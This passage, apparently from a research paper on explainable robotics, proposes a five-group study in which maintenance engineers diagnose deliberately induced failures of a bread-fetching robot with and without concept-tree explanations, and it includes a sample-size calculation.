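No published study seems to have given concept trees and a robot's failures to the people who would repair the robot. Wen and colleagues corrected example mistakes themselves. Zhang and colleagues' participants and the engineering students Sagar and colleagues surveyed didn't have to repair anything.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to produce failures with known causes. They could train one version of the bread robot with wrong door labels, another with wrong bread labels and a third on runs that leave out an important situation. They could impair the motor control in a fourth. Engineers who maintain robots but had no part in building this one would watch a recording of each failure and choose a repair: more images of doors, more images of bread, new example runs or better motor control. Some recordings should show correct choices, so that researchers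 can measure how often the engineers find faults that aren't there.

The engineers would work in five groups:

| Group | What they receive besides the recording and the chosen skill |
|---|---|
| 1 | nothing |
| 2 | all the concept values, without the tree |
| 3 | the decision path with named concepts |
| 4 | the same path with numbered features |
| 5 | a named path from a different failure that ended in the same skill |

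Group 2 is important because an engineer might find a misread door just by comparing eleven values with the image. If group 3 did no better, the tree would add nothing to the diagnosis. The difference between groups 3 and 4 would measure the value of the names. Group 5 receives a plausible but false explanation. If its members trusted the robot as much as group 3 did, their trust would not depend on whether the explanation was true.

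The main measure would be the share of failures for which each engineer chose the right repair, and time would be a secondary one. Because training is quick, the researchers could also carry out many of the chosen repairs and check whether the robot improved. To measure trust, they could ask engineers whether to let the robot go ahead with each choice, and count the answers separately for right and wrong choices. They should test participants' predictions on new scenes with the tree hidden, so that participants can't simply follow its tests.

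The study would have to be larger than most earlier ones. Suppose each engineer examines 12 failures, about half of the diagnoses are right, and the engineers' underlying success rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Detecting a 15-point difference between two groups with 80 per cent probability would then take about 25 engineers per group, or about 125 across the five groups. The two Ms. Pac-Man studies and the one by Silva and colleagues had 95 participants in total. Fewer engineers would be enough if each worked under several conditions, but those who had already seen the named concepts might recognise them when shown only numbers.
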